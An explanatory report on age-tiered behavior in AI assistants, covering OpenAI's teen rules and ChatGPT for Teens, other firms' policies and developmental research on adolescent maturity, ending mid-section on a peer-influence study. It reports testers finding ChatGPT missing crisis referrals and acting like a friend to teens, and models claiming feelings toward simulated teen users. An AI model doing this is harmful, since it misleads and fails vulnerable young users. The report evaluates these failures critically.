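# Age-tiered behavior in AI assistants: what developmental science supports and how to handle differing legal ages

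## What is age-tiered behavior, and how do assistants apply it now?

Age-tiered behavior means that an AI assistant answers or acts differently depending on the user's known or estimated age band. The assistants discussed here are general conversational programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which people use for homework, medical questions, fiction and casual conversation. Two-thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds have used an AI chatbot, according to survey figures in the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the US nonprofit Common Sense Media.

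Suppose three people, aged 14, 17 and 35, each tell an assistant, "I want to lose four kilograms in a month, write me a strict meal plan." The 35-year-old will probably get a plan with a daily calorie target, and perhaps a remark that a kilogram a week is near the upper end of what health agencies advise. If the assistant applies rules for minors, the 14-year-old will get no calorie target. The assistant might decline to write a restrictive diet for someone who is still growing, describe ordinary healthy eating, ask what prompted the goal, and suggest talking to a parent or a doctor. An assistant with one set of rules for everyone from 13 to 17 will treat the 17-year-old the same way, even a week before the user turns 18 and can get the plan. An assistant with finer age bands could offer the 17-year-old sports-nutrition advice and a referral to a doctor without refusing anything.

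The answers in this example differ in content (the calorie target), tone (the gentle question), referral (the parent or doctor) and refusal. A company can change any of these without changing the rest. For example, it could give all three users the same facts and add a referral only for the youngest, which is a much smaller intervention than withholding the facts and much easier to justify.

### Terms, and three legal ages

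A tier is an age band, such as 13 to 17, and the rules that apply to it. A function is a kind of thing an assistant does, such as giving health facts, tutoring or romantic roleplay. A company can set tiers separately for each function, so a 15-year-old may be in a restrictive tier for roleplay and in no special tier for algebra. To place a user in a tier, the company needs age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age, such as asking for a birth date, estimating age from behavior or checking documents.

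Most tiers rely on a bright line, a rule that depends on one easily checked fact, such as a birthday, instead of individual assessment. This is in tension with the principle of evolving capacities in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, under which adult guidance should decrease as a child's abilities grow. Because those abilities grow gradually while a bright line changes how a child is treated overnight, any system of tiers has to compromise between the two.

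People easily confuse three legal ages. The age of majority is the age at which the law treats a person as an adult for most purposes, such as signing contracts; in most countries it is 18. The age of sexual consent is the age at which the law treats a person as able to agree to sexual activity, often with exceptions for partners close in age or for adults in positions of trust. The digital age of consent is the age at which a person can agree, without a parent's approval, to an online service processing their data. The European Union's data protection regulation sets it at 16 and lets member states set it as low as 13.

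The order of these ages varies by country. In 2025, a 15-year-old in Germany could legally consent to sex with another 15-year-old but needed a parent's agreement before an online service could process their personal data on the basis of consent. In England, a 15-year-old could legally consent to the data processing but not to sex.

Each age also affects a different part of what an assistant does. The digital age of consent determines whether a company may open an account or store a user's chats with only the user's consent. The age of sexual consent affects what an assistant can reasonably assume when answering questions about relationships or contraception. It does not determine whether the assistant may write erotica for the user. English law, for example, lets a 16-year-old have sex but treats a sexual photograph of that 16-year-old as an indecent image of a child. In practice, the threshold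 is 18 for adult material and for most of the rules that AI companies write for minors.

### OpenAI's Under-18 Principles

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in a long document called the Model Spec. On December 18, 2025 it added a section for minors, the Under-18 Principles, and announced them in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). They cover users aged 13 to 17 as a single tier and rest on four commitments:

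- to put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals;
- to promote real-world support by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources;
- to treat teens like teens, neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults;
- to be transparent by setting clear expectations.

The first commitment matters most because it sets an order of priority. OpenAI describes a different balance for adults in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it explains that it keeps the list of unbreakable rules short to maximize users' freedom within safety limits. Everything else is a default, such as tone or format, that a user can change by asking. The Under-18 Principles belong with the unbreakable rules and add safeguards on top of them, so a 16-year-old cannot talk the model out of the teen rules by explaining, however persuasively, that the diet is for a wrestling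 weigh-in.

The third commitment, "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults," is harder to apply. It rules out two errors but allows a wide range of behavior between them, and a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old would plausibly need different things within that range. OpenAI does not divide the tier further by age.

The December announcement lists six higher-risk areas in which the model should take extra care. Two later texts describe much of that care. One is OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), a policy paper for European lawmakers that sets out a baseline for every provider's under-18 rules. The other is the revised under-18 section of the Model Spec, which the Youth AI Safety Institute quotes from.

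| Higher-risk area | What the rules require of the model | Where OpenAI sets this out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | Never encourage either; point the teen to trusted people offline, and to emergency services or crisis lines if danger is imminent | December 2025 announcement; May 2026 blueprint |
| Romantic or sexualized roleplay | No first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even without graphic detail | Model Spec, as revised by August 2026 |
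| Graphic or explicit content | No graphic or immersive sexual or violent material | May 2026 blueprint |
| Dangerous activities and substances | No instructions, encouragement or shopping links for dangerous stunts; no help in getting dangerous or illegal substances | May 2026 blueprint |
| Body image and disordered eating | No ratings of a teen's appearance, no coaching in restrictive diets | May 2026 blueprint |
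| Secrets about unsafe behavior | No encouragement to withdraw from trusted adults or to hide things from them | May 2026 blueprint |

Some of these rules separate teens from adults much more than others. OpenAI forbids its models to encourage suicide at any age, so the teen tier in the first row mostly changes the referral. The model should urge teens more strongly to contact a parent, a counselor or a crisis line. The diet rule withholds something that an adult gets on request, as does the roleplay rule, which covers even scenes with nothing explicit in them. The rule on secrets affects teenagers' relationships with their parents. A 13-year-old hiding a dangerous online challenge and a 17-year-old keeping a private matter from a hostile family may need opposite advice. OpenAI's December wording covers only secrets about unsafe behavior, while the blueprint's phrase, "keep secrets from trusted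 adults", has no such limit.

OpenAI has also offered rules of this kind to outside developers. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides written policies for use with a safety classifier, a model that reads messages and labels those that break a rule. The policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. Self-harm and secrecy have no separate policies. OpenAI calls the list a starting point and says it is narrower than its internal rules. A classifier can spot the material these six policies cover in a given passage. Growing dependence on a chatbot is difficult to catch this way because it may build up over weeks of individually harmless messages. The research group everyone.AI, which advised OpenAI on the release, wrote a separate policy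 on exclusivity and overreliance.

In practice a tier can be little more than a paragraph of text, so one company's teen tier can be given to any competitor's model, at least as an instruction. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of how chatbots handle adolescents' conversations about mental health, condensed the Under-18 Principles into a short prompt and gave it to 18 chatbot models from a dozen families, including Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and professionals, avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence, refuse harmful requests while offering a safer alternative where one fits, and send a teen in immediate danger to emergency help. The evaluation ran 16,284 simulated conversations with the prompt and 16,271 without it.

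OpenAI's models may not fully follow the Model Spec. The company calls the document a target, usually no more than three months ahead of how its current models behave. It says the gap exists because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong lesson, and cannot cover every situation. OpenAI also keeps revising the text. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that on October 29, 2026, the company reorganized the whole document around five values, including harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

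### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI turned the tier into a named product. It did so under pressure from a string of lawsuits over harm to young people, some of whom had died, as ABC13 Houston's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) noted that day. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter the teen version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes the product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for these accounts; there is no separate app or model. The collection includes a filter called "Reduce sensitive content", which is on by default and which teens cannot turn off.

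The most visible addition concerns schoolwork. Study Mode, which OpenAI had built earlier, replaces finished answers with guiding questions, hints and comprehension checks. In the teen version, a "responsible homework reminder" appears when the user seems to be looking for a shortcut through an assignment, and steers them toward Study Mode. Teens or their parents can also set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default. These features are nudges, a weaker kind of tier than refusals, and they do little to keep anything from a teenager. A new "Show me the answer" option skips the tutoring, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found that a student could leave parent-set Study Hours by deleting a short tag from the message.

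A second group of changes deals with how the assistant presents itself. In its December announcement, OpenAI had named romantic roleplay as a risk. By August its rules went further, saying that the model should avoid romantic language altogether and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The passages of the revised Spec that the Youth AI Safety Institute quotes also prohibit the model from suggesting that it "has personal feelings for a U18 user" or pretending to have a body or physical presence. Reminders in the interface encourage breaks and identify ChatGPT as an AI. With these rules OpenAI moved from regulating what teenagers may read to regulating the kind of relationship they may have with the program. The evidence to support such rules would concern attachment and loneliness, and have very little to do with exposure to content.

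The rest of the design involves parents. A parent who links an account to the teen's can set quiet hours, manage voice mode, image generation, saved memories and Study Mode, and decide whether OpenAI may use the chats to improve its models. The parent cannot read the chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026). Instead, OpenAI notifies parents in a limited set of high-risk situations and restricts how much of the conversation a notification reveals. It added eating disorders to that set in August. This compromise between supervision and privacy is the same for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

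The Youth AI Safety Institute happened to have run its full set of teen tests on ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all, and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought were warranted, and it still talked like a friend to teens who treated it as a person. More than a dozen newly linked parent accounts received no alert when testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

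EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings, telling the Associated Press that the testers may have finished many of their trials before the parental controls had fully taken effect. That might explain the missing alerts, but not the missed referrals, which depend on what the model writes in the chat. The before-and-after design also can't separate the effect of the teen version from the effect of any other change OpenAI made to ChatGPT during those weeks. Still, the second round of tests is enough to show whether the product did what OpenAI had promised. Common Sense Media is also not a reflexive opponent of the company, since it had advised OpenAI on the developer policies in March.

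*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a broader comparison, found a similar pattern in models' conversations with simulated teen and adult users. With teens, the models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to offer small steps for the user to try alone and 10 points more likely to claim personal thoughts or feelings about the user. OpenAI's teen rules require tutoring in steps and not claiming feelings, so the models did treat the age groups differently, but in the opposite way from what those rules call for. Because the users were simulated, the size of the difference with real adolescents is still unknown.

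On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced a further restriction for teens. Within weeks, it would give them less operational detail about weapons and security systems than adults get, even when nothing in the chat suggests any intention to hurt someone. Teens can still ask how to prevent or de-escalate violence. The same announcement included measures for all users, such as automatically ending chats in which a user appears to fixate on violence, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) also describes. The weapons rule is a clear example of age-tiered behavior because if a 17-year-old and an adult ask the same innocent question about a rifle for the same history essay, the 17-year-old gets a less detailed answer.

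### What other companies do

One way to handle young users is a tier for ages 13 to 17, and Meta has a similar arrangement. Its apps admit users from 13, and its chatbot rules distinguish minors from adults. Meta tightened those rules in 2025 after public criticism. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta committed to training its models to avoid sexual flirtation and descriptions of self-harm with minors, and to keeping minors away from custom chatbots that other users had designed for sexual roleplay. It also deleted passages from an internal standards document that had permitted romantic interactions with children. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters but leave its general assistant open to them. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections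 for teens, including those involving chatbots, according to TechRepublic.

Google has two tiers of Gemini users under 18. Teenagers can use Gemini with their own accounts from 13, or from a higher age where their country sets one, and Google applies stricter content rules to them than to adults. In 2025, it also began to open Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, Google's parental-control service. Moving from the younger tier to the teenage one mainly changes who controls the account, while the content rules loosen at 18.

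Anthropic's consumer terms require users of Claude to be at least 18, so the company has no teen tier or teen rules to compare with OpenAI's. To keep out minors who sign up anyway, it flags chats in which a user claims to be under 18, disables accounts it confirms belong to minors, and in late 2025 was developing tools to detect subtler signs in conversation that a user is a minor, according to a summary by the aggregator Particle News.

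In October 2025, Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, announced that it would restrict one function to adults. Users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with characters by November 25 but keep their accounts and access to other creative features.

Companies can handle minors with a single teen tier, several tiers or an adults-only rule, and each approach has advantages and drawbacks. A single tier is the easiest to run and explain because it only requires judging whether the user is a minor or an adult. But it treats everyone within a five-year span the same, even though most people go from early puberty to being able to drive, work and leave school in those years. Several tiers fit that development better, but each added boundary needs its own justification and a more exact estimate of age, and software already struggles to tell 17 from 18. An adults-only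 rule spares the company from deciding what a 15-year-old may read, but 15-year-olds who obey it can't use the assistant as a tutor, even though they also avoid its risks. If they lie about their age instead, the assistant treats them as adults until something reveals that they aren't.

### The claim about developmental science

These choices could rest on law, fear of lawsuits, parents' wishes or a company's idea of decency, any of which might be a respectable reason. OpenAI cites developmental science. In December 2025, it wrote that its Under-18 Principles are "grounded in developmental science". In August 2026, it described them as "informed by developmental science" and also cited expert guidance, which is a weaker claim. The announcements say that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, but they don't name a study behind any of the six higher-risk areas. The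 only research that the August announcement describes in any detail supports Study Mode. It found that actively recalling and explaining material can lead to better understanding and longer retention than rereading it. As OpenAI describes it, this finding isn't limited to minors, so it would justify offering Study Mode to adults just as well.

The association's statement, which OpenAI quotes, asks developers to take "a more protective approach for younger users", so the younger the user, the stronger the protection. In its European blueprint, OpenAI wants policies to reflect the needs and capabilities "of different age groups", but it proposes one baseline for all users under 18.

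A tier is strictly grounded in developmental science only if it meets three conditions. Adolescents must differ from adults in some ability or vulnerability that matters for the function the tier governs. That difference must fade near the age at which the rule ends. The rule must also reduce the harm the difference causes, without burdening teenagers who don't need it too much.

Psychologists who study such differences separate two kinds of ability. Cognitive capacity is the ability to reason, remember and weigh options, which they measure with tests in calm conditions. Psychosocial maturity is self-restraint, regard for the future and resistance to others' influence when feelings or peers are involved. Cognitive capacity matters most for cold decisions, made calmly and with time to think, while psychosocial maturity matters most for hot decisions, made under emotion, time pressure or social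 influence. The maturity gap is the finding that cognitive capacity reaches adult levels some years before psychosocial maturity does. If this finding holds, the single tier from 13 to 17 groups together decisions that teenagers become ready for at different ages. A 16-year-old might be as able as an adult to read about contraception but much less able to break off an intense exchange with a chatbot at two in the morning. The ban on romantic language, the refusal to coach a diet and the rule about secrets would then each need separate evidence, but OpenAI makes its claim for all of them together.

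## When do reasoning and self-control reach adult levels?

The evidence for the maturity gap comes largely from a survey of 11 countries. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019) analyzed tests of 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 and concluded that cognitive capacity reaches adult levels at about 16 and psychosocial maturity some time after 18.

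The survey repeated a 2009 American study led by the psychologist Laurence Steinberg. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that cognitive scores in that study rose from age 11 to 16 and then stopped improving. On the psychosocial measures, 16- and 17-year-olds still scored below people aged 22 and over, and 18- to 21-year-olds scored below people aged 26 and over. The US Supreme Court had consulted such research in cases about juveniles, but nearly all of it came from the United States and other Western countries. Icenogle and colleagues wanted to know whether the pattern held elsewhere.

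### The eleven-country survey

Local teams recruited people in cities through flyers, newspaper ads and word of mouth, and aimed for at least 60 in each of seven age groups. Each participant spent two hours on computerized tests and questionnaires. The teams needed a parent's consent for everyone under 18, except in Sweden, where participants over 15 could consent for themselves.

Three tests made up the score for cognitive capacity and four made up the score for psychosocial maturity.

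| Test | What the participant does | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Backward digit span | Repeats a string of digits in reverse order | Cognitive |
| Working memory | Says whether an item belonged to a set shown a moment earlier | Cognitive |
| Verbal fluency | Produces as many words as possible in a minute | Cognitive |
| Resistance to peer influence | Answers a questionnaire about going along with others | Psychosocial |
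| Delay discounting | Chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later | Psychosocial |
| Iowa gambling task (modified) | Learns to stop playing card decks that lose over time | Psychosocial |
| Tower of London | Rearranges balls to match a pattern; the score is the wait before the first move | Psychosocial |

The psychosocial tests are meant to predict emotionally charged decisions, but participants took them individually in a quiet session with a researcher, who did not observe them resisting pressure from actual friends. The composite score measures dispositions that should matter under pressure. Experiments that add peers or rewards come closer to recreating that pressure.

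Across the whole sample, cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16, while psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line from 10 to 30. The second half of the conclusion is therefore weaker than it sounds. The data support the claim that psychosocial maturity is still rising at 18, but the pooled trend doesn't show when it stops rising.

Cognitive scores changed with age in all 11 countries. In every country except Jordan, they rose steeply until about age 16 and then flattened. In China, Colombia, India and Thailand, they rose slightly again toward the end of the age range.

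The age pattern for psychosocial maturity varied much more across countries. Maturity rose in a straight line in China, Cyprus, India, Italy, the Philippines, Sweden and Thailand. In the United States it rose through the teens and leveled off in the 20s, and in Colombia it improved until the mid-20s and then declined. In Jordan and Kenya, Icenogle and colleagues found no statistically significant age pattern. Self-restraint may develop differently there, or the tests may not capture it well. The team checked the peer-influence questionnaire for problems of this kind and dropped three items, but that doesn't show whether the other tests have them.

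Icenogle, the lead author, was more cautious in an earlier account of the same data, the doctoral dissertation *COMING OF AGE* (2018), which reported "numerous deviations" from the expected order. In some countries, self-regulation reached adult levels at the same age as cognitive capacity, or earlier, the reverse of a maturity gap. Icenogle called separate legal ages reasonable "at least in the U.S." and described their use elsewhere as "unclear". The abstract of the 2019 article recommends separate ages without that restriction.

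Icenogle and colleagues propose two legal age boundaries. They suggest 16 for situations in which time pressure, emotional arousal and coercion are unlikely to impair a decision, and "18 or older" for situations in which psychosocial immaturity may compromise judgment. They add that developmental science should inform legal age boundaries but not determine them.

The evidence supports a cutoff of 16 better than one of 18. Cognitive ability levels off near age 16 in ten of the countries, but psychosocial maturity shows no distinct change at 18. Lawmakers who choose 18 over 21 or 24 for emotionally charged decisions, and AI companies that end their teen rules at 18, need a further reason, such as the burden a higher age would place on young adults.

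### Why a larger study finds a later plateau

A second group, Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023), placed cognitive maturity at 18 to 20 in *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*. They combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Executive function means the abilities people use to pursue a goal, such as holding back an automatic response, keeping information in mind, switching between tasks and planning. The datasets contained 23 measures of it from 17 tasks. Two of the datasets followed the same people over several visits, so the researchers could check that the changes with age were not just differences between generations.

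Twenty of the 23 measures changed significantly with age, and they followed much the same curve. Between ages 10 and 15, accuracy improved by about 0.14 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). Improvement slowed between 15 and 18 and fell to about 0.02 standard deviations a year between 18 and 20. The pooled analysis detected no further gain after 20.

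Part of the disagreement with the eleven-country survey comes from the choice of tests. The survey's cognitive composite includes tests of memory and verbal fluency but not of inhibition, the ability to suppress an automatic response. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues included several inhibition tests, which showed some of the largest changes with age. Abilities measured within the same composite may also mature at different ages. *The longitudinal development of social and executive functions in late adolescence* cites a meta-analysis in which verbal fluency and planning kept improving into early adulthood, although verbal fluency is one of the three tests in the survey's composite, which plateaued at 16.

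The two groups also fitted different kinds of curves. Icenogle and colleagues used polynomials, which apply one formula to the whole span from 10 to 30, so the scores of 28-year-olds influence the estimated shape at 16. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues used splines, flexible curves that follow the data more closely at each age. They calculated the slope at every tenth of a year and used 10,000 simulations to estimate its uncertainty.

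The largest source of disagreement is probably the definition of "adult level". Icenogle and colleagues define it as the age after which the curve changes little. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues define it as the age after which they can no longer statistically distinguish the slope from zero. The second definition depends on sample size. A large enough study can detect a tiny improvement at 19 that a smaller one would miss, and so place the plateau later even though the teenagers are no different.

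In the same 2023 data, however, little development remains after 18. On average, more than 95% of the detectable change in accuracy between ages 8 and 35, and 99.7% of the change in speed, came before 18. At 0.02 standard deviations a year, an average 18-year-old trails an average 20-year-old by about 0.05 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 48% of 18-year-olds would score above the average 20-year-old, compared with 50% of 20-year-olds. This difference is real, but probably too small to justify any difference in how an assistant behaves.

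The study has limits that matter for a global product. All the participants lived in the United States, and their families generally earned more than the national average. One dataset supplied 85% of them and stopped at age 22, so the evidence about the later 20s comes from far fewer people. The study also deliberately used emotionally neutral tests, so its curve describes decisions made without strong emotion and can neither confirm nor refute the claim that self-control under pressure matures later.

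It is also hard to draw a clean line between the two abilities because studies classify similar tests differently. In the eleven-country survey, the Tower of London counts toward psychosocial maturity, and a longer wait before the first move is treated as a sign of restraint. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues classify very similar puzzles as tests of executive function, and on their tasks a faster response is generally a sign of maturity. Some of the maturity gap may therefore depend on which tests and scores researchers assign to each ability. This doesn't explain away the whole gap, since delay discounting and peer influence have no obvious place among the cognitive measures, but it is a reason to distrust any exact estimate of the gap in years.

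### Following the same children to 21

Most of this research compares people of different ages. *A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development in Seven Countries* (Folker, Bertrand and colleagues, 2025) instead tested the same 1,093 young people in Colombia, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Thailand and the United States at about 10, 14 and 17, and in some places again at 21. The tests were a working memory test, the Tower of London and the Stroop test, in which participants name the ink color of a word such as "red" printed in blue.

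On average, scores on all three tests improved between ages 10 and 17. Gains then slowed on the Stroop and memory tests, but Tower of London scores kept rising steadily to age 21. Those scores counted the puzzles each participant solved perfectly. The slowdown is consistent with the other two studies, though the pandemic disrupted the last round of testing. Some participants took the tests outdoors, others over a video link or alone at home, and several sites dropped out of parts of the analysis.

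The project isn't fully independent of the eleven-country survey, because both drew on a long-running study called Parenting Across Cultures and they share several authors. Still, the newer results help interpret the flat psychosocial scores in Jordan and Kenya. Adolescents in both countries improved with age on the memory test and the Tower of London, and the Kenyan group improved fastest of any site on both. So the flat scores don't mean that teenagers there had stopped developing. In Kenya, children solved many more of the Tower of London puzzles as they grew older, while the psychosocial composite, which includes hesitation on the same kind of puzzle, showed no trend.

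Scores differed widely between sites, and Folker and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they grouped the sites by national income. At age 10, the average Tower of London score was 1.24 out of 4 in Kenya and 2.05 in Thailand. The Kenyan group improved rapidly on the other tests but not on the Stroop test. The samples don't represent whole countries, so they don't support a separate Kenyan or Thai age of maturity. But the differences between sites show that a curve from Philadelphia or Pittsburgh may be a poor guide to when a teenager in Kisumu reaches a given level of skill.

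Folker and colleagues also describe a 2018 analysis by Steinberg and others of people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. It combined the Stroop test, the Tower of London and self-reported planning into a self-regulation score, which leveled off between 23 and 26. This different mix of tests therefore produced a plateau instead of a straight line.

A more basic difficulty is that combined scores may be harder to compare across ages than they appear. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, a Chinese study published in December 2025, followed adolescents between 10 and 18. From about 11 to 15, their performance separated into three distinct abilities: inhibition, switching between tasks, and updating information in memory. After that, inhibition and switching merged into one. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single general ability accounted for about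 three-quarters of the age-related change in a typical measure. If the Chinese result holds elsewhere, a combined score may represent somewhat different things at 13 and 17.

### What an average says about one teenager

A reliable average difference between age groups can still be a poor guide to a particular person. In the eleven-country survey, age explained about 9% of the variance in people's psychosocial maturity scores. The rest came from other factors, including temperament, upbringing, country and measurement error.

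This implies that 15-year-olds and 20-year-olds overlap considerably in maturity. The expected difference between them is only about 0.25 standard deviations, while people of the same age vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 on the same scale (the square root of 0.91). To get the expected difference, we multiply the correlation between age and maturity, which is 0.3 (the square root of 0.09), by the five-year age gap, which is 0.85 of the sample's standard deviation in age (5.91 years).

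If scores at each age follow a bell curve with that spread, about 40% of 15-year-olds score above the average 20-year-old, compared with 50% of 20-year-olds. A randomly chosen 15-year-old outscores a randomly chosen 20-year-old about 43% of the time.

These figures probably exaggerate the overlap in real self-control. By the same calculation, about 30% of 10-year-olds score higher than the average 20-year-old, which few parents would believe. A gambling game and a short questionnaire measure self-control imprecisely, and the measurement error makes age groups look more alike than they are. But correcting for it may not reduce the overlap much. Even if half the spread among people of the same age were measurement error, about 35% of 15-year-olds would still have better self-control than the average 20-year-old.

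Data from a single cohort show a similar pattern. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency*, which tests the idea that teenagers' desire for excitement develops faster than their self-control, measured self-regulation in more than 1,100 young people at each of five ages. On a scale from 2 to 8, the average score was 5.26 at age 15 and 5.61 at age 20. Given the spread of scores at 15, about 38% of 15-year-olds would score higher than the average 20-year-old.

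The average at age 11 in that cohort was 6.05, higher than at 20. Tiers based on these scores alone would therefore give 11-year-olds more freedom than university students. That would be a mistake, because 11-year-olds know less, have less experience and depend more on adults. Self-regulation is only one factor in how vulnerable a user is, so some protection of children can make sense even if self-regulation doesn't rise steadily with age.

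The overlap also doesn't mean a company should replace age cutoffs with tests of maturity. A single test identifies mature individuals poorly. Among the adolescents Folker and colleagues followed, Tower of London scores at 10 and 14 correlated at only 0.27. An assistant that sorted users by a five-minute puzzle would also misclassify many of them, and users could practice the puzzle.

Because of this overlap, a company can't justify a tier by saying that a particular 15-year-old lacks the self-control of an adult. Many 15-year-olds have as much of it as an ordinary 20-year-old. The company can still say that 15-year-olds are, on average, somewhat more impulsive than 20-year-olds and that it has to draw a line somewhere. The same caution applies to cold decisions, where the averages are even closer by the later teens. For example, a teenager's ability to consent to a medical treatment depends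 on understanding that treatment, which none of these tests measures.

### Where the age of 25 comes from

Many people have instead heard that the brain isn't fully developed until 25, a claim newspapers were spreading by the mid-2000s. Williamson (2005), in the Washington Post article *Teens’ Risk-taking All in Their Heads?*, reported that a study at the US National Institutes of Health had found that the brain region that inhibits risky behavior is not fully developed until that age. The psychiatrist Jay Giedd, who led the study, had expected maturity by 18 or sooner. "So this threw us," he said, according to HeraldNet's reprint, *Study shows teens’ brains ill-prepared for driving*. The article was about car crashes and presented the finding as relevant to driving laws.

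Giedd may have offered the number more tentatively before that. *Brain matures at 25 myth*, a copy of a Wikipedia entry, quotes a remark, apparently made by Giedd in about 2004, that if researchers had to choose a number, "we'd probably go to age 25." In March 2006, *Teens undergo fast brain makeover*, a news item based on a Chicago Tribune story, linked the number to Temple University, where Steinberg worked. According to the Wikipedia entry, by 2022 Steinberg was unsure where the number had come from.

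Scientific organizations have helped sustain the idea that the brain matures in the mid-20s. In BrainFacts' *The Short Answer* (2019), a video from the Society for Neuroscience's public education site, the neuroscientist Nick Spitzer corrects the belief that brains finish developing at puberty, saying that they don't fully mature until the mid-20s. He adds that they continue to change throughout life, which the popular version of the idea leaves out.

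In BBC Science Focus' *‘Your brain isn’t fully formed until you’re 25’*, a neuroscientist argues that no data set or specific study supports the claim, even though it now appears in official advice and criminal sentencing. This slightly overstates the history, since the 2005 article did point to a study. But a study of one region can't establish when the whole brain is finished, and whether a brain counts as finished depends on what researchers choose to measure.

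Brain imaging shows that development continues past adolescence. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* describes a study of 103 healthy people aged 5 to 32 in which connections between brain regions were still maturing in adulthood. It also describes a study in which networks involving the cingulate cortex, a region deep in the middle of the brain, were diffuse in children, less diffuse in adolescents and beginning to look focused in adults with an average age of 22. The networks involved in social and emotional functions developed most.

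None of this evidence singles out 25 as the start of adulthood. *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, published in November 2025, examined how the brain's wiring is organized from infancy to old age and found major turning points at about 9, 32, 66 and 83. Someone who wanted to define adulthood by neuroscience could now argue for 32 with at least as much support as for 25. The turning points are changes in the layout of connections, and a different brain measure would give different ages.

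It is also difficult to explain a person's behavior from a brain scan. Finding that teenagers' brains differ from adults' on average doesn't show that the difference causes teenagers to behave differently. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Teen Brain*, written by a research psychologist, raises the possibility that turmoil in teenagers' lives shapes their brains instead. Experience changes brains at every age, so a scan at one moment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

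Tests of behavior are more useful than brain scans for setting an age line because they measure something much closer to what the rule is about. Executive function levels off by about age 20 on the tests that Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues used, while brain wiring keeps changing for another decade or more. If a 20-year-old and a 30-year-old plan equally well, the difference in their wiring is no reason to trust the younger one less to plan.

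## Do adolescents take more risks, and in which situations?

Most of the tests described so far took place in quiet rooms, but worries about teenagers usually concern situations such as a party, a car full of friends or a bad night. The most influential account of how teenagers behave in these situations is dual systems theory, which Steinberg and other researchers developed in the 2000s. Psychologists still rely on it. For example, *Shared and Unique Patterns of Dysregulated Dual Systems* (2026) applied it to problematic video gaming.

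### How dual systems theory explains risk-taking

Strang, Chein and Steinberg (2013) argue in *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking* that an imbalance between two brain networks leads to risky behavior in mid-adolescence. In this model, the network that handles reward and emotion becomes more reactive around puberty, so exciting things attract teenagers more strongly than they attract children or adults. The network that plans and restrains impulses matures slowly into adulthood, and is still developing in mid-adolescence when the first is near its peak. Risk-taking then declines as the first network becomes less reactive and the second grows stronger.

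In addition to the maturity gap, the theory includes a temporary surge in the desire for reward. It doesn't treat this surge as a defect, and Strang and colleagues point out that the same sensitivity to reward can push a teenager to work harder at school or seek other people's admiration.

Average questionnaire scores support both halves of the theory. In a study of 10- to 30-year-olds that Strang and colleagues cite, the desire for thrills peaked in mid-adolescence, while impulse control rose steadily with age. The Swiss cohort in *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* showed a similar peak. On a scale from 2 to 8, average thrill-seeking rose from 3.69 at age 11 to 4.40 at 15, then fell to 4.00 at 20. The number of different offenses participants reported also peaked at 15.

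### Do friends make the difference?

The best-known experiment on the theory, Gardner and Steinberg's *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005), tested how friends affect risk taking. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people, aged 13 to 16, 18 to 22, or at least 24, to take part alone or with two people of their own age. Participants completed two questionnaires about risk and played a driving game. In the game, a car moves across the screen and a traffic light turns yellow. The farther the player lets the car go, the more points it earns, but the car can crash at an unpredictable moment, which wipes out that round's points.

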